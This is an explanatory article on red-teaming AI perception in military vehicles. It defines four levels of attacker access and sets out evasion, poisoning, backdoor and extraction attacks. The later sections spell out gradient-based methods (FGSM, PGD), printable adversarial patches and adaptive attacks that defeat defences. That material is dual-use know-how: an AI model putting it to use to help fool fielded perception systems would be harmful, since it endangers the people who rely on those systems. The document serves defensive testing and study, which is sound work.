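# Red teaming AI-enabled battlefield systems at four levels of attacker access, from white box to hidden box

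## What is tested and what a red team does

An AI-enabled battlefield system is a military system, used in the field, with at least one critical component that depends on artificial intelligence. Examples include a drone that recognises vehicles in its video feed, a gun turret that aims automatically, and a truck that needs a neural network to steer itself across country. A truck whose only AI is dictation software in the cab does not qualify, because that component is not critical. The definition comes from *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme of field exercises against such systems.

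Militaries have a red team play the enemy to try to find out how badly a real one could make the AI component fail. The results depend heavily on what the team is allowed to know and access beforehand, which can range from the model's complete inner workings to only what a bystander could see.

### From the scene to the wheels

One example of a system to test is a hypothetical unmanned ground vehicle the size of a small buggy. It carries cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and must drive off-road to a goal several kilometres away as fast as the ground allows. Similar systems exist. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes RACER, an off-road driving programme that produced software that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle over rough country without GPS or a pre-mapped route. Soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the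 software for long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise in November 2025.

Data takes a fast route and a slow route through such a system. On the fast route, cameras and lidar turn the scene into images and point clouds, and a trained model interprets them on the spot, a step called inference. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's slides for bidders, breaks the process down for a ground vehicle. Perception software locates the vehicle, labels what is in view (such as grass or rock) and builds a three-dimensional map from small cubes called voxels. Planning software estimates which parts of the map the vehicle can cross and how uncertain that estimate is, then picks a path. Low-level control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

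The slow route runs through the developers' computers. Recorded sensor data goes into a store, where staff sort and label it. Developers train a model on it, evaluate and package the result, and send it to the vehicles. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, says retraining for new terrain once took weeks and now takes a day. This helps a unit that has just moved to unfamiliar terrain, but it also means that images gathered where an enemy can arrange the scenery may shape the model within a day. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, treats this as an inherent trade-off of retraining on operational data.

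The human supervisor is also part of what is tested. At Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for targets as a team. According to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, a Spanish account of the US Army's article, the operator set the route by marking a grid over a passable corridor, and the vehicles read the terrain with their own sensors. Each detection reached the operator as a cropped image, and no vehicle could fire until a human approved. The supervisor therefore controls firing, but nobody approves each steering decision, and the supervisor may never see an image of an object that the detector misses.

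### Models that label and models that write

The models in the imaginary vehicle are discriminative. They learn a boundary between categories, such as passable and impassable ground, and place each new input on one side of it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, puts most such models under "predictive AI" and treats generative AI, which produces new content such as text, separately. The distinction matters to a red team because the attacks differ. A detector takes in pixels and gives out a label, usually with a location and a confidence score, so it is easy to count the objects it missed and the ones it reported that were not there. A language model takes in instructions along with everything else it reads, so an attacker can try to hide his own instructions in that material.

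In 2026, US forces use discriminative models for perception in autonomous vehicles and drones, and for aided target recognition, which marks likely targets for a gunner or pilot. DARPA limited its exercises to these models because it expected them to spread widely in near-term military systems. Text generators are used mostly at headquarters. CBS News (2026) reported that the operations centre for the African Lion exercise in Morocco relied on Maven, the Pentagon's system for sifting battlefield data and suggesting priorities. Military and industry sources told CBS that operators query Maven through Anthropic's language model Claude. This division between vehicles and headquarters may not last. ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming* covers an August 2026 event at which the Army Research Lab presented ways for soldiers to direct teams of air and ground robots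 in ordinary language, though this was research, not fielded equipment.

### Adversarial examples and the four attack families

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Let *f* be the model, *x* an image it labels correctly, and *δ* the alteration. Then *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example if *δ* is small by some agreed measure (for instance, no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount *ε*) and *f*(*x* + *δ*) differs from *f*(*x*). A person would label both images the same way. The attacker may accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or want a particular one (a targeted attack).

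Researchers had shown this for spam filters by 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found an efficient way to compute the alterations, and Szegedy's group showed that deep neural networks for image recognition were easy to fool. The reason is not fully settled. One explanation, reported by Vassilev and colleagues, is that models rely on image features that human perception does not use, so an alteration can change those features while remaining almost unnoticeable to a person. High accuracy on a test set is little evidence that a model will resist these attacks, because accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs and attackers search for unusual ones.

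Feeding such an input to a finished model is an **evasion attack**. In the best-known case, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on road signs and, without altering the sign classifier, caused it to misread them under a range of physical conditions.

**Poisoning** happens before the model enters service. DARPA gives the example of a data store that developers use to retrain a vehicle's perception. An intruder who manipulates the store could produce a model that performs badly in one environment but does well on the test range. A poisoned model can also contain a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until the attacker shows it a chosen trigger, such as a certain pattern.

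In **model extraction**, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records the outputs and uses them to build a copy. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who attacked the email protection of the security firm Proofpoint in roughly this way. The researchers trained a shadow model and used what they learned from it to get past the real filter.

**Recovery of training data** also starts from a model's responses, but the attacker tries to work out what data the model was trained on. Suppose the developers of the imaginary vehicle had no pictures of frozen ground. An enemy who reconstructed enough of the training set could spot the gap and expect the vehicle to perform poorly in winter. The National Academies use missing cold-weather data to illustrate why a model becomes inaccurate in service.

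A copied model or a recovered picture helps an attacker mostly by contributing to a later evasion attack. Neither slows a vehicle down by itself, so an assessment that counts only immediate damage can undervalue them.

### What a red team does

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the term "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security.

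DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) quotes NIST's definition of a red team as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation's security. The red team does this to improve that security, by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, who are called the blue team. While an ordinary tester checks whether a system meets its requirements, a red team starts with something an enemy would want and looks for a way to get it, including ways the requirements don't cover.

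An AI red team tests a system's AI components by attacking them. DARPA defines the scope with the term "AI attack effect", an impact on an AI-enabled system that manipulates its output and so degrades or denies its operation. Breaking into a vehicle's computer and altering the model so that the vehicle steers wrongly is in scope because the harm passes through the AI, but taking over the steering directly is out of scope, even if the result is the same, because that is ordinary hacking.

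For the imaginary vehicle, the red team wants to lower the average speed by misleading the perception software, and the blue team wants to keep it high. DARPA set the same contest for its first exercise. Speed is a good measure because it captures the whole chain from camera to wheels. If the vehicle normally covers 6 km in 20 minutes, it averages 18 km/h. If false obstacles add 4 minutes of braking and detours, the average drops to 15 km/h. The same drop could result from hundreds of perception errors or only two, because errors that the planner ignores don't slow the vehicle.

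An attack can work without causing a confident error. RACER's software slows the vehicle when its evidence is ambiguous, which is sensible but lets an attacker delay the vehicle just by creating ambiguity. Dust and fog have the same effect, so the red team needs runs without an attack, over the same ground and in similar weather, before it can attribute the delay to the attack.

Some practitioners complain that red teams look too narrowly. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to hunting flaws in individual generative models and neglects the people, software and procedures around them. Bastian made a similar point about military systems in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He said that attackers can target the environment, sensors, data pipeline and communication links, but that earlier work has been "overly focused on the model".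 He added that industry's red teams concentrate on language models and largely neglect the classic machine learning in battlefield systems. These are practitioners' judgements, and Bastian had a programme to promote, but the two complaints come from quite different parts of the field.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. They measure a component against its specification, and they usually test a machine-learned model on hold-out data, which are examples the developers kept back from training. They also choose trade-offs, such as the one between precision (the share of reported targets that are real) and recall (the share of real targets that the model reports). Raising one tends to lower the other. The National Academies suggest that a system for fixing and engaging targets may need high precision at the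 expense of recall, while a surveillance system may need the reverse.

Operational test and evaluation puts the system in conditions close to those in which it will be used, with a red team acting as the enemy. It will reveal problems that hold-out data may miss, such as a dirty lens or a landscape that has changed since the training pictures were taken. Hold-out tests are easy to repeat and can expose poisoning that lowers accuracy generally, but they fail if the enemy has also tampered with the test data. Backdoors can go undetected in both kinds of testing because, according to the National Academies, trying every possible trigger is intractable. The Academies recommend using a monitor to track the model's performance in service and having testers simulate a backdoor attack to check whether the monitor detects it.

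US policy already calls for testing against an enemy. A January 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge whether systems under that office's oversight were tested rigorously in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". Cybersecurity testing follows an established sequence. Testers work with the developers to find weaknesses, then attack as an adversary would, and repeat both stages in the operational phase. Bastian told bidders in March 2025 that nothing comparable existed for AI, and that the Pentagon had neither proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams nor a testing ground for them.

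### Why laboratory results may mislead

Most published attacks come from laboratories. DARPA objects that the researchers had "pristine control" of the input or training data and unrestricted access to the model, and that both conditions could give a false idea of how well the attacks would work in military use.

In many papers, the attacker already has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, with no explanation of how he got them. In a fielded system, the weights sit behind network protections and access controls. The National Academies formally found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems.

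The other difficulty is controlling the input. In a laboratory the attacker can edit the pixels of a stored image, but on a hillside he has to change an object in the scene, which the camera then views from a changing distance and angle, in whatever light and weather there is. At 18 km/h the imaginary vehicle takes 6 seconds to close from 40 metres to 10, and a camera that takes 10 pictures a second records the object 60 times. A pattern that causes the model to err in three of those pictures will probably fail if the software combines evidence over time.

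DARPA concludes that earlier research gives a large upper bound on the effect of these attacks, and that nobody knows whether they reach it in practice. The web page for DARPA's *SABER* programme describes the operational risks as largely unknown. The upper bound is fair for a given technique under ideal conditions, but less convincing as a limit on what an enemy could do, because real attackers do not confine themselves to techniques from the literature. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without any elaborate computation. The National Academies also qualify their own finding by noting that an attacker who cannot reach the target model may develop the attack on a more accessible one and then use it against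 the target.

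## Four levels of attacker access

How much an attacker must rely on a stand-in model depends on what he knows about the real one and whether he can query it, meaning choose its inputs and see its outputs. A red team specifies this before a test in its threat model, which states what the assumed attacker wants, knows, can observe and can change. The access level is the part of the threat model that covers knowledge and queries. DARPA names four levels (white, grey, black and hidden box), but researchers disagree about what several of these names mean.

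### Seven questions

The names of the access levels are easier to define using seven separate questions. The first five are whether the attacker knows the model's architecture (the type and arrangement of its layers), its weights, its training data, the preprocessing that turns raw sensor readings into model inputs, and any defences. The sixth is whether the attacker can query the model. The seventh is how much of the output the attacker sees, which could be a score for every possible label, the winning label alone, or only what the whole system does next.

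A **white-box** attacker knows the model in full. A **grey-box** attacker knows some of its design, data or weights. A **black-box** attacker knows nothing of the inside but can submit inputs and observe outputs. A **hidden-box** attacker can do neither, and works from public information and what he can see from outside. For the imaginary ground vehicle, the answers might be:

| Question | White box | Grey box (one case of many) | Black box | Hidden box |
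|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture of the perception network | Known | Known | Unknown | A guess from public sources |
| Weights | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training images and lidar scans | Known | Has similar footage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Preprocessing, such as resizing images and building voxels | Known | Partly known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Defences, such as a check of camera against lidar | Known | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
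| Can he submit inputs of his choice? | Yes, on his own copy | No | Yes, perhaps a limited number | No |
| What does he see of the output? | Scores, labels and every internal value | How the vehicle drives | Labels such as "rock", perhaps with scores | How the vehicle drives |

The entries in the grey-box column could differ considerably, and some grey-box attackers can also query the model. The white-box attacker can query it with almost no effort or risk, because he can run it on his own computer, where nobody will notice.

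The last row matters more than it may seem. Suppose the model gives "rock" a score of 0.55 for an object, and the attacker's first alteration lowers it to 0.52. If he sees scores, he knows the alteration helped. If he sees only labels, he still gets "rock" and learns very little. If he sees only the vehicle and it slows down, he can't tell whether it slowed for the object or for a patch of dust.

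### Where published definitions disagree

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST (2025) published to give the field a common vocabulary, sorts attackers by knowledge into only three levels: white, grey and black box. Its white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including the training data, and the definition also covers attackers who know the defences and adapt to them. But its chapter on evasion uses "white box" to mean knowledge of only the architecture and parameters (weights). *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, uses the same narrower definition, while *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) adds the training data.

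The training data makes little difference for evasion, since anyone who has the weights can compute an attack without it. Leaving out the defences is more serious, because an attack that beats the undefended model may fail when the defence is on, and a team that didn't know about the defence couldn't have tried to work around it.

"Grey box" causes the most confusion. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, the grey-box attacker lacks the weights, and has either the architecture or some similar training data. NIST accepts that case, but also accepts an attacker who has the model and its parameters and lacks the training data. Several papers that propose defences use the term in yet another way. Their grey-box attacker has the entire model, and the only thing he lacks is some knowledge of the defence:

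- In *DAFAR* (2021), he doesn't know that a defence exists.
- In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018), he knows the method of defence but not its parameters.
- In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (2018), he can query the model and even compute its derivatives, and lacks only some secret data, called fingerprints, that the defence uses.

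Suppose an enemy has stolen the vehicle's weights but doesn't know that its software checks camera detections against the lidar. He is a white-box attacker by the definition in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* but a grey-box attacker by the one in *DAFAR*. If he instead has no weights and has only read about the architecture in a paper by the developers, he is a grey-box attacker in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* but a black-box attacker in the neural fingerprinting paper, which uses that term for attackers without the weights. So a claim that a model "withstood grey-box attack" could mean that the attackers had all of the weights or none of them.

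Part of this disagreement is about which secrets a defender can count on keeping. *DAFAR* concentrates on its grey-box attacker because confidentiality and product packaging make it hard to learn everything about a model and its defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, considers it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm stays secret, even from a black-box attacker. This rule comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works and keep only something small, such as a key, secret. By that standard, a test can fairly withhold the fingerprints, but hiding the existence of the defence favours the defender too much. Militaries probably guard their software better than most companies do, but they are also more likely to lose a system to an enemy who can take it apart.

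*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) tests a defence called SHIELD against a series of attackers. It addresses the problem of names with a table showing whether each attacker has the architecture, the weights, the defence strategy and the defence parameters, so readers don't have to rely on the labels. The paper uses weak, moderate and strong grey-box restrictions. Under the strong ones, which the original study of SHIELD had used, the attacker gets only the architecture.

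Definitions of "black box" differ on whether the attacker can query the model. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, equates black-box access with access to an inference API, a software interface that takes inputs and returns the model's outputs, in the *Black-Box Optimization* entry of its catalogue of attack techniques. In its general definition, NIST says only that the attacker "might have query access", but it assumes query access when it describes black-box evasion.

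*Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), another survey, splits black-box access in two. An adaptive black-box attacker can query the model but knows nothing about its training. A non-adaptive one can't query the model but knows what kind of data the developers trained it on, and so develops attacks on a stand-in model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also counts access to the training data as a form of black-box access. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* classes an attacker with similar data but no weights as grey box. The table above follows that usage, so that "black box" always means the attacker can query the model.

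Black-box access isn't necessarily the realistic default for battlefield systems. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because the attacker needs no knowledge of the system and uses interfaces that are open for normal use. This is reasonable for a cloud service that anyone can pay to use, but the imaginary vehicle has no such interface. An enemy may find it harder to get a single query answered than to find a paper describing the architecture.

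### Kinds of access in ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the catalogue that contains the black-box entry, uses its own categories of access instead of the four boxes. Its July 2026 version lists gaining access to the model as one of an attacker's possible aims, with access ranging from full knowledge of the model's internals to the physical environment where the system collects its data. Resilient Cyber's *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS* gives ATLAS's four kinds of access, in slightly older wording, as full model access, inference API access, access through a product or service that uses the model, and physical environment access.

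For the vehicle, full access would mean having the model itself. API access would mean being able to send images straight to the perception software. Access through a product might mean having a working vehicle and seeing how it reacts, without a direct connection to the model. Physical access could be as simple as being able to leave something beside the track.

These kinds of access match the boxes only roughly. Full access is white box, and API access is black box. Product access is a weak form of black box in which the attacker sees behaviour instead of labels. Physical access comes closest to hidden box, but it describes what the attacker can do to the scene and implies no knowledge of the system.

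MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* mentions using queries to find out what categories a model recognises and which family of models it belongs to, to check that an attack works, and to deliver it. An enemy with a captured vehicle could do all of this except the delivery in his own workshop. He would then face the rest of the fleet with no queries but a good deal of knowledge, so no single box name would describe the whole operation.

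ATLAS has no separate access category for partial knowledge but covers much of it under reconnaissance, which includes searching journals, preprints and technical blogs. MITRE points out that organisations often train an open-source architecture on their own data, so an attacker who learns which architecture they chose can build a more realistic stand-in. If the public files include parts of the deployed model, he can compute attacks on those directly. It therefore makes sense to classify an attacker by what he knows, not how he learned it. A hidden-box attacker who finds a reliable published description of the network becomes a grey-box attacker.

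### Where "hidden box" comes from

"Hidden box" is a much rarer term, and its use for AI systems seems to come from DARPA. On 17 January 2025, DARPA's *Request for Information* (2025) invited companies and universities to describe techniques that consider "a spectrum of relevant adversarial access threat models". It listed white, grey, black and hidden box without explaining them. A longer version of the notice also asked how much knowledge of the tested system each technique needed to work, which is arguably a better question because the answer doesn't have to fit one of four categories.

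The solicitation for Bastian's programme followed on 12 March. Its opening table defines twelve terms, including "sensor" and "AI kill chain", but none of the four access levels. It later calls for bidders with experience of "reduced access threat models, such as gray, black, and hidden box methods". The order suggests that a hidden-box attacker has the least access, but the solicitation doesn't specify what that access is.

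A prospective bidder then asked whether the exercises would offer different levels of access, "whitebox vs greybox vs blackbox vs no box". DARPA answered yes in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), but wrote "hidden-box" instead of "no box" without commenting on the change. DARPA probably regards the two terms as roughly equivalent, though whoever wrote the reply may just have used the programme's usual word. DARPA does not appear to have published a definition since.

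Treating them as equivalent doesn't settle the meaning, because researchers define "no-box" in at least two ways. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker can't access the target's training data or its outputs. He has only a few samples, which the target very probably labels correctly. The number is limited because with as many samples as the developers had, he could train a model much like theirs, and his lack of access to their data would no longer matter.

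*Adversarial Example Games* (2020) also rules out queries, but gives the attacker a target dataset and a set of models, *F*, that contains the target. *F* can be as broad as all networks of a certain general design, which tells the attacker almost nothing about the target, or so narrow that it contains only the target, which tells him exactly which model he faces. This definition of "no-box" therefore includes an attacker whom most other papers would call white box. The 2022 definition is much closer to what DARPA seems to have in mind.

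Even the 2022 definition of a no-box attacker doesn't quite fit a battlefield, because that attacker cannot watch the vehicle drive and an enemy on a hillside can. He may see it brake for tall grass and conclude that its perception software has trouble with vegetation. If he then drags a log onto the track to see how the vehicle reacts, he has in effect made a query, with the vehicle's movement as the output.

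It seems sensible to draw the line there. A hidden-box attacker can watch how the vehicle copes with whatever it meets, but can't stage scenes repeatedly to learn from its reactions. If a red team stages fifty scenes and adjusts its attack after each one, it has roughly the equivalent of fifty noisy black-box queries, and its result will overstate what an attacker who can't do this could achieve. One bidder asked whether the red team could track vehicles during or between runs and adapt its attacks to them. DARPA replied that the team would learn from operational assessments, but without any back-and-forth with the blue team. The reply doesn't specify how much staging and watching a hidden-box run allows.

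### Why the levels do not form a ladder

The four levels clearly rank attackers by strength only at the ends. An attacker who knows everything about a system and can also query it can do whatever a less privileged attacker can. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* relies on this when it says that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. The implication depends on how thorough the evaluation is, because a white-box team may not try every attack that its knowledge allows.

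*A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* appears to contradict this, claiming that in most scenarios grey-box attacks are more potent and transfer better than white-box ones. That could be true of particular methods, but an attacker with full knowledge is always at least as strong as a grey-box attacker, because they can ignore some of what they know and use the grey-box method.

The middle is harder to order. Attacker *A* is at least as strong as attacker *B* if *A* has everything *B* has. But if *A* has the vehicle's training images and no queries, while *B* has queries and no images, neither is at least as strong as the other. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* calls *A* a non-adaptive black-box attacker and *B* an adaptive one. Which would do more damage depends on the details. If *B* gets three queries and sees only labels, *A* is probably more dangerous. If *B* gets thousands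 and sees scores, *B* may well be more dangerous. A red team that tested only one of them can't assume that its result covers the other.

The four names also cover many more than four kinds of attacker. Five yes-or-no questions about the attacker's knowledge give 32 combinations. Multiplying by the four possibilities for queries (none, or queries that return scores, labels or only behaviour) gives 128. Removing the 32 in which the attacker has the weights without the architecture, which hardly makes sense, leaves 96, most of which fall under "grey box". Real cases vary even more, because an attacker can have half the training data or an old version of the weights.

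The level of access can also differ between parts of a system. Let *s* be the scene in front of the vehicle, *g* the camera and preprocessing that turn it into an input, and *f* the perception model, so that the output is *f*(*g*(*s*)). Suppose the developers used a model whose weights anyone can download, but the enemy knows nothing about the camera, its exposure settings or how the software crops and resizes its pictures. The system is then white box at *f* and hidden box at *g*. The enemy can calculate which change to the input would fool the model, but has to guess what to place in the scene to make the camera produce that change. Conversely, the camera might be a commercial product that the enemy can buy and study, while the model is unknown.

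With several sensors, there are more such combinations. For the vehicle in DARPA's first exercise, Bastian's slides list optical, thermal, GPS, lidar and radar data, as well as an index of vegetation cover. An enemy could fully understand the camera but know nothing about the lidar, and if the software compares the two, that ignorance may stop him. Assigning a single access level to the whole vehicle would hide this difference between sensors.

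### Knowledge and the power to change things

An access level also doesn't specify what the attacker can alter. NIST treats this separately from knowledge, in a list of six capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code. The fifth is whether an attacker who tampers with training samples can also choose their labels. The sixth is query access. The box names don't map neatly onto NIST's scheme because "black box" usually describes both what the attacker knows and his ability to query the model.

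An enemy with white box access has a complete copy of the vehicle's model and can design a perfect attack, but he can't deliver it if he has no way to put anything in front of the vehicle's sensors or into its software. A soldier who controls the valley the vehicle must cross is a more immediate problem. He starts with hidden box access, knowing nothing about the model, but he can try one obstacle after another. An intruder who can write to the store of training data might do more harm than either, even without knowing any of the model's weights.

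According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the inputs, to present it. A red team told only that it will work "at grey-box level" therefore doesn't know whether it may attempt a backdoor.

A usable threat model for the vehicle would be more specific. The attacker knows the architecture and has 500 images of similar terrain, but doesn't have the weights or know about the lidar check. He may make 200 queries that return only labels. He may place objects up to a metre high beside the track, but may not touch the vehicle, its radio links or its training data.

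## White-box assessment with full knowledge of the model

A red team that has the imaginary vehicle's perception model, including its weights, can calculate, rather than guess, which change to the scene will make the model err. The calculation uses the same mathematics that the developers used to train the model.

### From the loss to the altered image

The calculation starts from the loss, *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), a number that measures how wrong a model with weights *θ* is about an input *x* whose correct label is *y*. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the model's score for the correct label. For a picture of a rock, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "rock" a score of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the score is only 0.1.

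In training, developers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. They use it to adjust the weights and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓ*L*, which has one entry for every pixel value. A positive entry means brightening the pixel would raise the loss, and a negative entry means darkening it would.

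The attacker also accepts a limit, *ε*, on how far any pixel may move. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, define the "most-adversarial example" as the input with the largest loss among all those within *ε* of the original. The fast gradient sign method approximates it in a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

The attack changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. To get a particular wrong label *t*, an attacker instead computes the loss for *t* and subtracts the step, which makes *t* more likely.

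A single step is crude, because the gradient describes the loss accurately only near the point where the attacker computed it. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size *α* and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*ₖ, *y*)))

The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than *ε* back to the limit, and keeps all values within the range a camera can record. If *ε* is 0.03 and *α* is 0.01, a pixel can reach its limit in three steps, and later steps can move it back toward its original value if the gradient changes sign. Testers often repeat the search from several random starting points, since one run can get stuck where no small step helps.

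### A toy case with 10,000 inputs

A very simple model shows why knowing the gradient helps an attacker so much. Suppose the model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and reports an obstacle if the score is above zero. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.01, and the object in front of the vehicle scores 0.5.

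Changing one input by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is negligible. But an attacker who knows the sign of every weight can make all 10,000 changes lower the score. The total shift is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0, so the score falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the model no longer detects the obstacle.

If an attacker picks the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel out. Their sum typically has a size of 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01, so the score stays close to 0.5. An attacker with full knowledge changes every input by the same amount but gets a sum 100 times as large.

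Partial knowledge also helps an attacker. If the attacker gets 55% of the signs right, 5,500 changes help and 4,500 hurt, for a net shift of 0.1, or ten times the random result. This is part of the reason attacks computed on a stand-in model can work.

The example illustrates the value of knowing the model, but it doesn't measure how a real detector would perform. Real detectors are nonlinear, their weights differ in size, and an attacker who places an object on a hillside can't control 10,000 pixel values separately.

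### Patterns that survive movement

The methods above alter one stored image, but a pattern printed for the track has to work across changing distances, angles and light. Expectation over transformation is a way of looking for such a pattern, *P*. Instead of raising the loss for one picture, the team raises its average over many simulated views:

maximise over *P*: E[*L*(*θ*, *t*(*x*, *P*), *y*)], with *t* drawn from *T*

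Here *t*(*x*, *P*) is the picture of scene *x* with pattern *P* in it, after the software changes the distance, angle or brightness. *T* is the range of changes the team considers, and E means the average over them. At each step the software draws a batch of views, computes the gradient for each and uses the average gradient to adjust the pattern. Anish Athalye and colleagues developed the method and produced a 3D-printed turtle that a vision model labelled as a rifle.

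Suppose pattern *A* lowers a detector's confidence by 0.9 in one view out of ten and has no effect in the others, while pattern *B* lowers it by 0.4 in all ten. The average reductions are 0.09 and 0.4, so the method selects *B*, as an attacker would want. But a pattern *C* that lowers confidence by 0.9 in five views and has no effect in the other five averages 0.45, so the method would select it over *B*, even though the detector would still find the object in half the views. A high average therefore doesn't guarantee success against software that combines evidence from many frames.

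A printed pattern also has to survive the printer and the camera. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, designed patterns to hide cars from a detector called YOLOv3, which gives each candidate box an "objectness" score for how likely it is to contain an object. They minimised

max(*S*) + *a* · NPS(*P*) + *b* · TV(*P*)

where max(*S*) is the highest objectness score in the picture. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which are hard to reproduce physically. The constants *a* and *b* set how much these penalties matter. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the smoothness penalty on a similar detector. With no penalty, their pattern reduced objectness by 33% on average. A moderate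 penalty raised this to about 80%, and a very heavy one lowered it to 47% by smoothing the pattern into nearly uniform colour.

Simulating more conditions may not always help. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog and snow to the search for a roof pattern, the resulting pattern cut objectness by 54% instead of 73%, and they concluded that weather simulation was unnecessary. But they also measured average precision, which summarises how well a detector separates real objects from everything else across all confidence thresholds. By that measure, the weather-trained pattern was the stronger attack, lowering average precision to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for the other pattern.

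Simulating the views also requires an accurate description of the camera and the preprocessing, which a team may lack even if it has the model's weights.

### What success and failure prove

A successful white-box attack proves that a weakness exists, because anyone can rerun the model on the altered input and check the output. An enemy might still be unable to find the weakness or deliver the attack.

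A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the search may have missed an input that works. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly, and an attack spoils 60 of those. The model's accuracy against the best possible attack is then at most 30%, and a better attack might reduce it to 5%. *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, in the documentation for the HEART model-testing library, describes white-box attacks as the worst case for the defender but warns that they can still fail despite the attacker's knowledge. Running a library's standard attack is a sensible start, but a low success rate may only mean that the attack didn't suit the model.

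Some defences make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. One family of these, which Xu and colleagues call gradient masking, hides or distorts the gradient that the attack relies on. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds values, so a tiny change to a pixel often has no effect on the compressed picture and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who knows this can compute the gradient with a smooth function in place of the compression, then test the resulting attack on the real system. An attack redesigned for a particular defence is called adaptive.

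Adaptive attacks have a long record of success. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers who knew the defence broke both JPEG compression and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small pieces of other pictures. It also cites a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Because of this record, evaluators now expect people who propose a defence to attack it themselves, with full knowledge of how it works.

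*ARMOR* shows how researchers do this in 2026. It describes a defence for detectors that look for cars from above. During training, the defence blacks out the background and puts patches of random pixels on the cars, so that the detector learns to rely on the car and ignore things stuck to it. Wang and colleagues used 780 pictures of one side street for training and another 63 for testing. They compared an undefended YOLOv3 detector, the same detector after ordinary training on the street pictures (fine-tuning), and the ARMOR version. The figures are the average confidence that a car is present, and detectors normally report a car when their confidence is above 0.5.

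| Patch on the car's roof | Undefended | Fine-tuned | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Designed for the undefended detector | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Designed for the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Designed for the undefended detector, printed and photographed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The fine-tuned column shows a weakness that a tester would miss without white-box access. Fine-tuning seems to help a little against a patch designed for another model, raising confidence from 0.14 to 0.36, but the benefit disappears when the patch is designed for the fine-tuned detector itself.

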